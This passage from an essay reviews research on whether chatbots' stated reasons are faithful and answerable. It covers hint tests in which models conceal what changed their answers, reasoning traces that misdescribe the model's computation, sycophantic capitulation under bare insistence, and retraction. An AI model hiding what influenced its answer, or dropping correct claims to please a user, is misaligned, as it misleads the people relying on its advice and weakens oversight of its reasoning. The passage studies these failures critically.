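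Unlike an explanation written afterwards, reasoning that a model writes before it answers might affect the answer, because it is already in the context when the model answers. If the model first writes that anti-inflammatories can weaken lisinopril, that sentence can turn a likely "Yes" into a "No".

A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of inside the model. If the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find intermediate steps that would lead there.

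Another way to find out whether written reasoning matters is to tamper with it. In an older experiment on Claude models, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. How far the answers depended on the text varied a great deal from task to task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that inserts a reason into a model's reasoning, for example that it should leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted text does influence what models produce, and they tend not to disclose it. (Whether a model should own words that somebody else inserted is another matter.)

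### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually measure faithfulness, the match between a model's stated reasons and what produced its output, by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

The best-known version is by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who tested two models from early 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it came to use them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

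Young ran a larger test on 12 models, nearly all of which have published weights. Each answered 498 questions, some from a general academic test and the rest from a set of graduate-level science problems. Young gave each model every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to wrong answers. One hint only moved the target option to the top of the list and changed few answers. The other five changed 10,276 answers in total. Young then used two methods to measure whether the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

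| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
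| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases and the phrase search found one in 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most in the cases involving the professor. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's view, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on it. Presumably many models mentioned the professor and then argued for the same option as if on its merits. If so, "acknowledged" covers both answers that only mention the professor's view and answers that give it as a reason, and the 97.3% is a poor guide to whether a reader would learn why the answer changed.

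By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, with no strong relationship to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. I would therefore not quote any of these numbers as the rate at which models disclose their reasons. They do show that omissions are common, since even the best model left out the hint in about one case in ten.

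Some of those omissions may not be unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Young used the least random setting but ran each combination only once. Some of the answers that switched to the hinted option might have switched without the hint, in which case the reasoning omitted nothing important by not mentioning it.

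The reply a user reads is much less informative than the reasoning behind it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split across 10,506 changed answers. The acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%.

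Young thinks this gap suggests that models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room to mention the hint. Asking the model afterwards why it chose that option would be a better test of this. Still, someone who reads only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

A hint can also influence a model's answer without appearing as a step in the argument. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility of a slight bias that builds up silently during the reasoning. Suppose a model weighs ten separate points and, with no hint, each has a 50% chance of favouring option C. The chance that at least six do is about 38%. If the hint raises each point's chance to 60%, the chance of at least six rises to about 63%. No single point needs to be false or to rely on the hint, so a reader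 could check every sentence and still miss the hint's influence.

Models' explanations do better when they are tested on whether they help anyone predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanation of an earlier choice. The explanations helped for every model in the study, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But they could also mislead. In a case about whether to swerve to avoid pedestrians, a model acted against its own explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. The test suits the patient's purposes quite well, because a reason like "the two drugs do different jobs" should help her predict what the chatbot would say about other pairs of drugs.

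### What models can report about themselves

Hint tests measure what models mention without being asked, but other research tests what they can report when asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave new preferences to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. "Macbeth", for instance, was shopping for a flat. Each character cared about five features, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to +100 so that nobody could guess the preferences. Then they fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character. The training examples showed which option the character picked but not the weights.

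The models learned to choose as the characters would. The researchers then asked them, in new conversations, how heavily they were weighting each feature. The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind GPT-4o's actual choices, and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those were in separate conversations.

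Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is fairly strong evidence that models can state some of their explanatory reasons, at least for choices that depend on weighing a few features, though few requests for advice are that simple.

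It is less clear how the models do this. The fine-tuning might have stored a fact like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model looks up when asked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could report accurately from such a stored self-description without monitoring the decision itself. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this open. The difference would matter to the patient, because a pharmacist who says "I go by the leaflet" may be right about her habits but wrong about what she did this time.

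Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way in which people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour, while others have to infer it from her face or from what she says. To find out whether models have anything similar, researchers compare a model's reports about itself with the guesses of another model that has the same outside evidence. The results conflict:

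- Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model that they had trained on the first one's behaviour.
- Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The answers matched a model's own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other, similar models.
- Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Song and colleagues then found that a different model could infer the setting just as well from the same text.

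Even the success is limited. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could predict its own answer by working it out and then reporting some feature of it. A person can likewise find out what she would order by imagining a menu, but this won't tell her why she prefers the fish. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and examined the model's reports about its own state. Fenoglio summarises the outcome as a limited and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness.

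*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys this work, calls the evidence mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether the same parts of the network both make a decision and produce the report about it. If they do, the report is more likely to be genuine introspection. This seems better than comparing accuracy alone, because a well-informed outsider can match an accurate self-report by luck or good inference.

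### People invent reasons too

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice, so it would be unfair to fault only machines for this. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all denied it.

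Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with everyday theories about what usually influences people. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard a situation described tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Song and colleagues made much the same comparison with language models, using another model as the outsider.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first reported experiments on "choice blindness" in 2005. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice most of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

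Plunkett and colleagues cite studies in which people did better, reporting fairly accurately how much weight they gave each factor in a decision, with a best correlation of about 0.80. They suggest that their trained models reach a similar level. The comparison is loose because the models had practised on correct reports and had learned preferences that the researchers chose for them.

Chatbots' explanations are often wrong about what caused their answers, but that alone doesn't show that chatbots can't be answerable. By that standard, the shoppers couldn't be answerable either. The evidence from people doesn't show that chatbots are as good as people at giving reasons, though. There was no difference in quality for the shoppers to notice, so whatever they said about quality had to be wrong. The models in Young's test were answering questions that had a right answer, and a hint led them to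 give a wrong one.

### What a reason still has to do

Hieronymi's account explains why the shoppers remain answerable. A shopper who says her pair has the finest knit has told the researchers what she takes to count in its favour. If they put all four pairs under a magnifying glass and she sees the knit is the same, she has to find another reason or stop claiming that hers is better. The knit probably didn't cause her choice, but her claim now depends on it. In a later choice-blindness study, participants who saw the same faces again tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. Invented reasons, or at least the choices they support, can affect what people do later.

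The same standard applies to the ibuprofen advice. Suppose the chatbot explains that the two drugs do different jobs, and the patient replies that drugs with different jobs can still interfere with each other. An answerable speaker would have to show why that doesn't matter here, give an independent reason, or withdraw the advice. If the chatbot produced a new reason for the same conclusion each time she refuted one, its advice would not depend on the reasons it gave. The patient can't tell which kind of speaker she is dealing with from a single explanation, so she has to challenge the chatbot's reasons and see whether it changes its advice when they fail.

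Fenoglio would say this still misses the point, because even accurate self-reports show only that a system's words correlate with its internal states. I think that is right about the reported weights, since a thermometer could display an accurate account of its own wiring. But if accurate self-report isn't enough to make a speaker answerable, a speaker that misreports its internal states isn't obviously disqualified.

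Explanatory reasons matter most when the hearer can't assess the justification. The patient can check a remark about kidneys against the leaflet. But if the chatbot tells her that thirty studies, on balance, favour a treatment, she has to trust that the studies, and not something else in the conversation, led to that conclusion. People face the same problem with doctors who take money from drug companies. A doctor may sincerely believe that the money made no difference, but nobody can rely on her introspection to settle the question. Many journals and hospitals therefore ask her to declare the payment so that others can judge.

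Reporting a possible influence takes much less self-knowledge than explaining a decision. In Young's test, the professor's opinion was in the prompt, so a model needed no insight into its own workings to report that the opinion was there and might have affected its answer. The failures to mention it are therefore harder to excuse than Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. Even Haiku could have given a better reply, which was that it couldn't say how it had arrived at 95 but that carrying the 1 would confirm it.

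## Responding to pressure and to charges of inconsistency

When the patient reminded the chatbot of its earlier remark about blood pressure, it withdrew its approval of the ibuprofen. That was right, but a chatbot that withdraws any claim a user disputes would have done the same. To tell whether hers is like that, she would have to know how it responds to bad objections.

A speaker who faces a conflict between two of her claims has three respectable options. She can drop one of them. She can show that they don't really conflict, as the pharmacist could have done if she had meant only a couple of days of ibuprofen. Or she can defend both while admitting that she can't yet see how they fit together. Physicists have done this for decades with general relativity and quantum mechanics, because the evidence for each theory is too good to give either up. She shouldn't ignore the objection, or capitulate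 by giving up a well-supported claim because somebody keeps insisting that it is wrong.

### Where conflicts turn up

A conflict within a single reply is the easiest to catch because a careful reader needs only that reply. A chatbot might approve ibuprofen at the start and then, at the end, tell anyone on lisinopril to avoid it. The start is already in the model's context when it writes the end, so it could correct the mistake in the same reply. In a long conversation, the two claims may be many pages apart, and the earlier one may no longer fit in the context. If it doesn't, the model can rely only on the user's report that it made the claim.

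People rarely ask the same question in two wordings, so they rarely notice when the answers conflict. Some of these conflicts are due to chance. A chatbot that approves the ibuprofen in eight conversations out of ten will give opposite answers in 32% of pairs of conversations, even if the wording never changes. Showing that the wording caused a conflict therefore requires asking each version many times.

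*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google short first-person stories that raise a moral question, and asked either whether the action was wrong or whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so its two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. Without pressure, the totals were within 7 points of 100%. After a user challenged a model's verdict, the total fell clearly in 37 of 90 combinations of model and challenge, and rose in only 9. The models had become more likely to answer "no" whichever question they were asked. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shift reached 26 points. Someone who asked only one of the two questions would have mistaken part of that shift for a change of moral opinion.

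### Rejecting a step in one's own proof

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes conflicts that are less likely to be due to chance. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs for 300 logic problems, in which every step must follow from earlier ones. In one proof, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inferred A from "A or B", as if someone who knows that Anna or Ben is at home could conclude that Anna is. For each of the nine best models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from every proof that contained any and asked the same model separately whether the step was valid. Every model rejected all the invalid steps it was shown, gave counterexamples, and on average rated the mistakes as easy to spot. In scorekeeping terms, the models had committed themselves to steps that they denied when asked.

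Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn these counts into an "epistemic stability index". If r is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects when asked separately, the index is

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

A model with no such proofs scores 1, and a model whose every proof conflicts with its own judgments scores 0. Because of the logarithm, the first few conflicts lower the score most. Going from none to 10% reduces it by 0.23, while going from 80% to 90% reduces it by only 0.05. The number 5 sets how steep the penalty is, and the researchers chose it as a reasonable default.

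| Model | Conflicting proofs out of 300 | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

The share is easier to interpret than the index, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou confuse the two. They take GPT-5.2's 0.62 to mean that each of its proofs has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with its own judgments. The counts give 19%, which is still a lot for mistakes that the model itself rates as easy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also conclude that for more than half of the nine models, a given proof is more likely than not to contain such a conflict, but by the counts this is true of only two.

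A model with a high index can still reason badly. If it consistently treated "A or B" as proof of A, it would accept its own invalid proofs and could score a perfect 1. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept this, and add that a model with a low index can find its own mistakes if someone asks it to check. They still think stability is worth more, because a different system can do the checking. The patient could take advantage of low stability by opening a new conversation and asking only whether drugs with different jobs can interfere with each other. The index doesn't measure how a model responds when someone points out a conflict, so that needs a different test.

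### Good objections and bare insistence

A simple measure is how often a system changes its answer after a good objection, minus how often it does so after bare insistence. Suppose one system changes its answer 80% of the time after a good objection and 70% of the time when the user merely insists, while another does so 60% and 5% of the time. The first responds to more good objections, but it scores only 10 points, against 55 for the second.

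The difference affects how much a user can infer when a system changes its answer. If half of all challenges contain a good objection, the objection was good in 53% of the cases where the 80/70 system changes its answer, compared with 92% for the 60/5 system. But the difference shouldn't be used alone, because a system that changed its answer after 15% of good objections and never under insistence would score 15 points and beat the 80/70 system while ignoring most good objections.

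Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured something close to these two rates in four small models with published weights. When a model first answered a question wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. When it first answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The last column of the table shows the difference between their two averages.

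| Model | Wrong answers corrected after the note | Right answers abandoned after the user's suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | +36.6 |

The two Llama models, both from 2024, gave up right answers under pressure more readily than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the two rates come from different questions. A model may have been less certain of the answers it got wrong, and so more willing to change them regardless of what anyone said. The pressure also included naming a wrong answer, which is more than simply insisting that the model is mistaken.

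Changing an answer under insistence can also correct a mistake, so it matters whether the first answer was right. Suppose the 80/70 system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 90 right, and then faces bare insistence on all of them. It gives up 63 right answers and corrects 7 wrong ones, leaving 34 right. If it had started with only 20 right, changing its answers at the same rate would raise the total to 62.

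Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a general formula. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons when challenged, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

so a challenge helps whenever a is below c/(c + k). Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, with a challenge that expressed doubt and gave no reason. One of them, Qwen3-4B, got 66% right at first. When it had room for a long reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but repaired 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens, it repaired only 12.3% and accuracy didn't clearly change in either direction.

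The extra room seems to have let the model work through the problem again. This suggests refining the rule against yielding to insistence, so that insistence can be a reason to check an answer but not a reason to change it. If a pharmacist is asked "Are you sure?", looks at the interaction chart again and changes her advice, she changes it because of the chart. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a conflicting result, in which empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones and corrected no wrong answers. However, it deals with short factual answers, and a model that misremembers who composed a concerto has little to work out again.

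### Opinions move some models, doubts move others

Researchers call the habit of telling users what they want to hear "sycophancy". *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023) in which the question "are you sure?" alone led ten models of the time to change 46% of their answers on average. Huang and Zhang found that the result for newer models depends heavily on what the user says, so no single figure can summarize it.

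They replayed each conversation twice, once with a line of pushback from the user and once without, and counted only the difference between the two. In one of their stories, somebody pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged this acceptable in all 21 trial answers, and did so again when asked to restate its verdict. When the user said, fairly confidently, that the action was wrong, the model changed its verdict to "wrong".

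Across 240 stories, a fairly confident contrary opinion changed 38% more of GPT-5 mini's verdicts than no pushback did, while a mild expression of doubt changed only 5% more. For Claude Haiku 4.5, doubt had the larger effect, at 22% compared with 13% for the opinion. Neither measurably changed Claude Opus 5's verdicts. Across ten of the models, how much contrary opinions moved a model was almost unrelated to how much doubts did. A test that uses only one kind of pushback can therefore miss that a model is easily swayed by another kind.

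The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. But the user had given no reason to change it, and models sometimes changed even verdicts on which all their trial answers had agreed. Most of the models also ran without the written reasoning that many products now use, and Lee's results suggest they might have done better with it.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most of the polite challenges, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without recalculating, and a contrary opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it announced a recalculation,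 showed none and stated a new wrong value. A count of changed answers would not distinguish between the two models' changes.

Models can also be less likely to abandon an answer under pressure when their reasons for it are already in the conversation. When Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full and correct derivation, pushback increased how often it abandoned that answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points. When the replacement gave only the result and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. But a flawed derivation also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer in response to expressions of doubt, and when they repeated the test on new problems, the benefit of a correct derivation was no longer clear.

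### Learning to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. If raters favour replies that agree with them even slightly more often than accuracy warrants, training passes that preference on to the chatbot. The best-known support for this explanation comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, often favoured a well-written sycophantic reply.

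This shows that approval can reward agreement, but not that models first learn to agree from approval. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then on example answers, and then on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of small models whose developers had published a version from each stage. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after training on example answers was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by about 4 points on average.

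One of the tests covers maths and medical questions, and counts how often a model drops a correct answer when a user argues against it. All three families did worst before any training in answering questions, when they dropped between 59% and 78% of their correct answers. That could mean that agreement comes from ordinary text, in which people often give way, or that a model with no training in conversation doesn't treat its earlier answer as something to defend. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results from other recent work. Some researchers find that untrained models abandon about half their answers under a bare challenge, while others find that the tendency to give way grows mainly during preference training. These studies test untrained models in different ways, so the question is still open. If Yang and colleagues are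 right, developers who fix only the ratings will leave most of the problem in place.

### Refusing a warranted revision

A pharmacist who sticks to her advice after a patient shows her a warning against it in the leaflet is no more responsible than one who changes her advice because the patient frowns. The models that Ma and colleagues tested left between 36% and 46% of their wrong answers uncorrected after receiving a note that supported the right one. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, they left more than 80% uncorrected, although the notes for that set came from Wikipedia pages and may not always have established the right answer.

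The models also corrected fewer answers, by 7 to 15 points, when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. Some extra caution is reasonable, because a reference work usually deserves more trust than a stranger, but a user's own words can still contain good evidence.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its right answers when a user pushed back. On one set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing a note fell by 54. The correction rate minus the capitulation rate therefore fell by about 21 points, even though a test that counted only capitulation would have shown a large improvement. On a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced capitulation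 by 42 points and increased warranted corrections by 10, so the trade-off is common but avoidable. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept warranted corrections helped in many cases but did not remove the problem.

Lee found the same problem with a different method. He shifted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B along a pattern that separated the answers it kept from those it abandoned. A strong enough shift made the model more likely to keep its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It stopped abandoning right answers, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change. The model gave these answers without reasoning first, and Lee's other results suggest that the two tendencies no longer change together when it can reason. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, likewise finds that a model's willingness to revise its answers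 doesn't show that it revises the ones that are wrong.

### Arguing a model out of what it had right

It is sometimes reasonable to keep a claim even when one can't answer the argument against it. A pupil who meets a clever "proof" that 1 equals 2 should conclude that it contains a mistake before he finds the division by zero, because he has far better reason to trust arithmetic than his ability to spot a trick.

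Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether models protect anything in this way. They define a core belief as one on which so much else depends that giving it up would force changes almost everywhere. The idea comes partly from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web, with some nearer the centre than others. Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and described some certainties as hinges, which must stay fixed for any inquiry to be possible. On his view, people rely on certainties such as "I have hands" to decide what counts as evidence, so they don't infer them from evidence.

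The researchers chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They concede that Madrid is less central than the others. They tested eight models available in October 2025, among them GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each dialogue began with the user denying one of the propositions and the model defending it. The user then applied four kinds of pressure:

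- appeals to friendship and trust, which made agreement a condition of the relationship;
- doubts about whether something that learned everything from training data can know anything;
- attempts to turn the model's own small concessions against it;
- criticism of how the model was arguing, such as a charge of evasiveness, in place of a reply to its arguments.

None of these offered any evidence about the proposition itself.

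Sokol and colleagues got every model to give up a proposition it had defended. The October models usually gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship often worked on their own. Some of the February models resisted these appeals and explained what was wrong with them. But they still gave way, sometimes after further criticism of how they argued, to the philosophical argument that a system that can't check its reasoning without relying on that same reasoning has no right to reject any particular claim.

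The illustrated dialogues, in which models declare among other things that the Earth is flat, show that models capitulate but not how often. The researchers ran each combination of model and proposition five times and counted it as a failure if the model gave way even once. A model that gives way in 20% of conversations would therefore be counted as failing about 67% of the time, assuming the conversations are independent. The user's next move could also depend on the model's last reply, so the number of turns a model lasted is only a rough guide to its firmness.

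Sokol and colleagues count a model as capitulating if it either endorses the false claim or explicitly suspends judgment, but not if it admits uncertainty while still affirming the fact. Their summary of results doesn't separate endorsements from suspensions, although the two should be judged differently when the challenge is philosophical scepticism. Scepticism can't justify endorsing the false claim, because if nobody can know the shape of the Earth, nobody can know that it is flat.

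Suspending judgment is harder to fault. Philosophers have taken sceptical arguments seriously for more than two thousand years, and some have recommended this response. Sokol and colleagues report that the models kept their position when they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they didn't. They take this as evidence that the five propositions didn't work as core beliefs for the models in these dialogues, though they don't conclude that the models have no core beliefs. But this behaviour also resembles the responsiveness to argument that Pettit and Smith thought people must assume in anyone they argue with. It seems unfair to fault a model for ignoring reasons in one test and for following them in another.

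However, the sceptical argument applies as much to the existence of Australia, or to whether ibuprofen is a painkiller, as it does to the Earth's shape. A model that suspends judgment about the Earth's shape but still works out the time difference between London and Sydney hasn't become a sceptic, because it has dropped only the claim the user was attacking, which is typical of capitulation. Follow-up questions of this sort could distinguish scepticism from capitulation, and it would then be fair to count only the selective suspensions of judgment as failures.

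The models could also have done as the pupil does and kept the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this at the point of capitulation, but this is almost true by definition, since a model that did it wouldn't have capitulated. It would be more informative to know how often models did it earlier in the dialogues and for how long it worked.

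The researchers acknowledge that they didn't put people through the same dialogues. They predict that people would more often concede the argument and keep the belief. That is probably right about most people, but a fair number of philosophy students will agree by the end of a seminar that they can't know whether the external world exists, and then continue to act as if it does.

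## Taking a claim back

Once the pharmacist accepts the patient's objection, she ought to withdraw her advice. Philosophers of language treat withdrawing a claim as a separate act that a speaker can attempt and fail to perform. Much of the recent debate goes back to John MacFarlane, who holds that a speaker has to retract an assertion once it is untrue as judged from her present situation. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) illustrates his view with a car owner who says on Tuesday that the car is beyond repair. On Friday a mechanic says he can repair it, so the owner has to take the remark back.

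Teresa Marques objects that someone who loved bubblegum ice cream at five and prefers pistachio at 75 has nothing to retract. That seems right for ice cream, but advice about tablets is more like the remark about the car, because somebody may still be relying on it.

### What makes it a retraction

In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto describes retraction as an act that ends an earlier act's effects on what people owe each other. While a pharmacist's advice to take some tablets stands, she owes the patient reasons for it, and the patient may repeat it to her husband on the pharmacist's authority. Both stop when the pharmacist retracts the advice, but retracting it doesn't change the fact that she gave it or undo the patient's having taken any tablets.

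On this account, the retraction takes effect only if it meets six conditions:

1. The pharmacist gave the advice at some earlier time.
2. The advice came off as an act. Even a lie does, so she could retract one. A wedding with a fake priest doesn't, so a court annuls it by declaring that it never took effect.
3. The advice was her own. A parent who says "He takes it back" about a rude child is only inviting the child to do so.
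4. The relevant audience recognises that she is withdrawing it.
5. The advice is still in force.
6. It is the kind of act that someone can undo. Nobody can take back a greeting.

The pharmacist should also want to undo the advice, believe that her words will do so, and act accordingly afterwards. If she doesn't, Caponetto regards the retraction as flawed but generally still effective. Retracting advice need not mean admitting fault. If the patient's doctor finds a previously unknown kidney problem, the pharmacist should withdraw her advice even though she was justified in giving it.

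Several other things she might do look like retraction but leave the advice standing:

| What the pharmacist does | Example | What happens to the original advice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes her mind | She checks a chart after closing time and tells nobody | It stands, and the patient may still rely on it |
| Corrects a detail | "I said three days, but make it two" | It stands in its corrected form |
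| Apologises | "I'm sorry I was short with you" | It stands |
| Contradicts herself | "Nobody on lisinopril should take ibuprofen," with no mention of what she said before | It stands beside a claim that excludes it |
| Denies having said it | "I never told you that" | She disowns it without withdrawing it |
| Retracts it | "I take back what I told you about ibuprofen" | She no longer has to defend it, and the patient may no longer rely on her word for it |

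When someone openly admits that their advice was false, people usually hear this as a retraction, even without the words "I take that back". But a speaker can also retract advice without thinking it false. A pharmacist who still suspects that a drug combination is fine may withdraw her advice because she hasn't seen the patient's kidney results and doesn't want to answer for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who takes back a claim but keeps acting on it has retracted it. Kukla's *The Ethics of Retraction* builds on earlier work with Dan Steinberg, in which the two argued that a retraction fails unless the speaker convincingly stops acting on the claim. They imagined a technology executive who says that women don't make good programmers, takes it back under pressure and goes on hiring only men. Caponetto thinks the executive has still retracted the claim. If a reporter later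 asked for his evidence, he could fairly reply that he had withdrawn it. In Caponetto's view, the executive was insincere in his explanation that he had been wrong to generalise. This seems right about the reporter's question, but women applying for a job there would have good reason to treat the retraction as worthless.

### What falls with the claim

When a speaker withdraws a claim she has used as a premise, conclusions that depend on it may lose their support, as Bussière-Caraes and colleagues point out. The same goes for conclusions a listener has drawn from it. By the time the pharmacist corrects herself, the patient may have concluded that she can take ibuprofen tonight, that her husband, who also takes lisinopril, can take it too, and that she needn't buy paracetamol. These conclusions may still be true, but the patient can no longer rely on the pharmacist's word for them and needs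 some other reason to believe them.

The pharmacist's reason, that the two drugs do different jobs, is still true after she withdraws the advice. Her mistake was to infer from it that they are safe together. If the patient has applied the same reasoning to two other medicines, that conclusion is in doubt as well, although the pharmacist never mentioned them. Just saying "I take that back" wouldn't alert the patient to this, so the pharmacist should also explain what was wrong. Explanations also make retractions believable. Kukla gives the example of someone who says she is hungry and then, when a friend offers to stop for food, says she isn't hungry at all. Unless she explains, the friend will still think she is hungry.

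A retraction can also leave the evidence for a claim unchanged. Kukla discusses a case from the philosopher Matthew Vermaire, in which an environmental scientist blames a paint factory for killing trout, then takes it back when the factory's owner is considering him for a well-paid job. Vermaire argues that anyone who knows the story has as much reason as ever to blame the factory. Kukla replies that the scientist has withdrawn his assurance, so nobody may now depend on his word, but other people can still cite him as a source for the original claim. Similarly, when a chatbot drops a correct answer because the user keeps insisting, the user has learned nothing new about the subject.

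The pharmacist has to tell the patient that she is withdrawing the advice, or the patient will go on relying on it. Caponetto argues that nobody can take back a promise alone on the couch, and that a philosopher can't retract a published claim by chatting to a friend in a bar. Kukla adds that a speaker can't retract a claim to one person and let it hold for others. The pharmacist therefore can't withdraw the advice for the patient and leave the patient's husband relying on it, though she can ask the patient to tell him. If she has given other patients the same advice for the same bad reason, she needs to tell them too.

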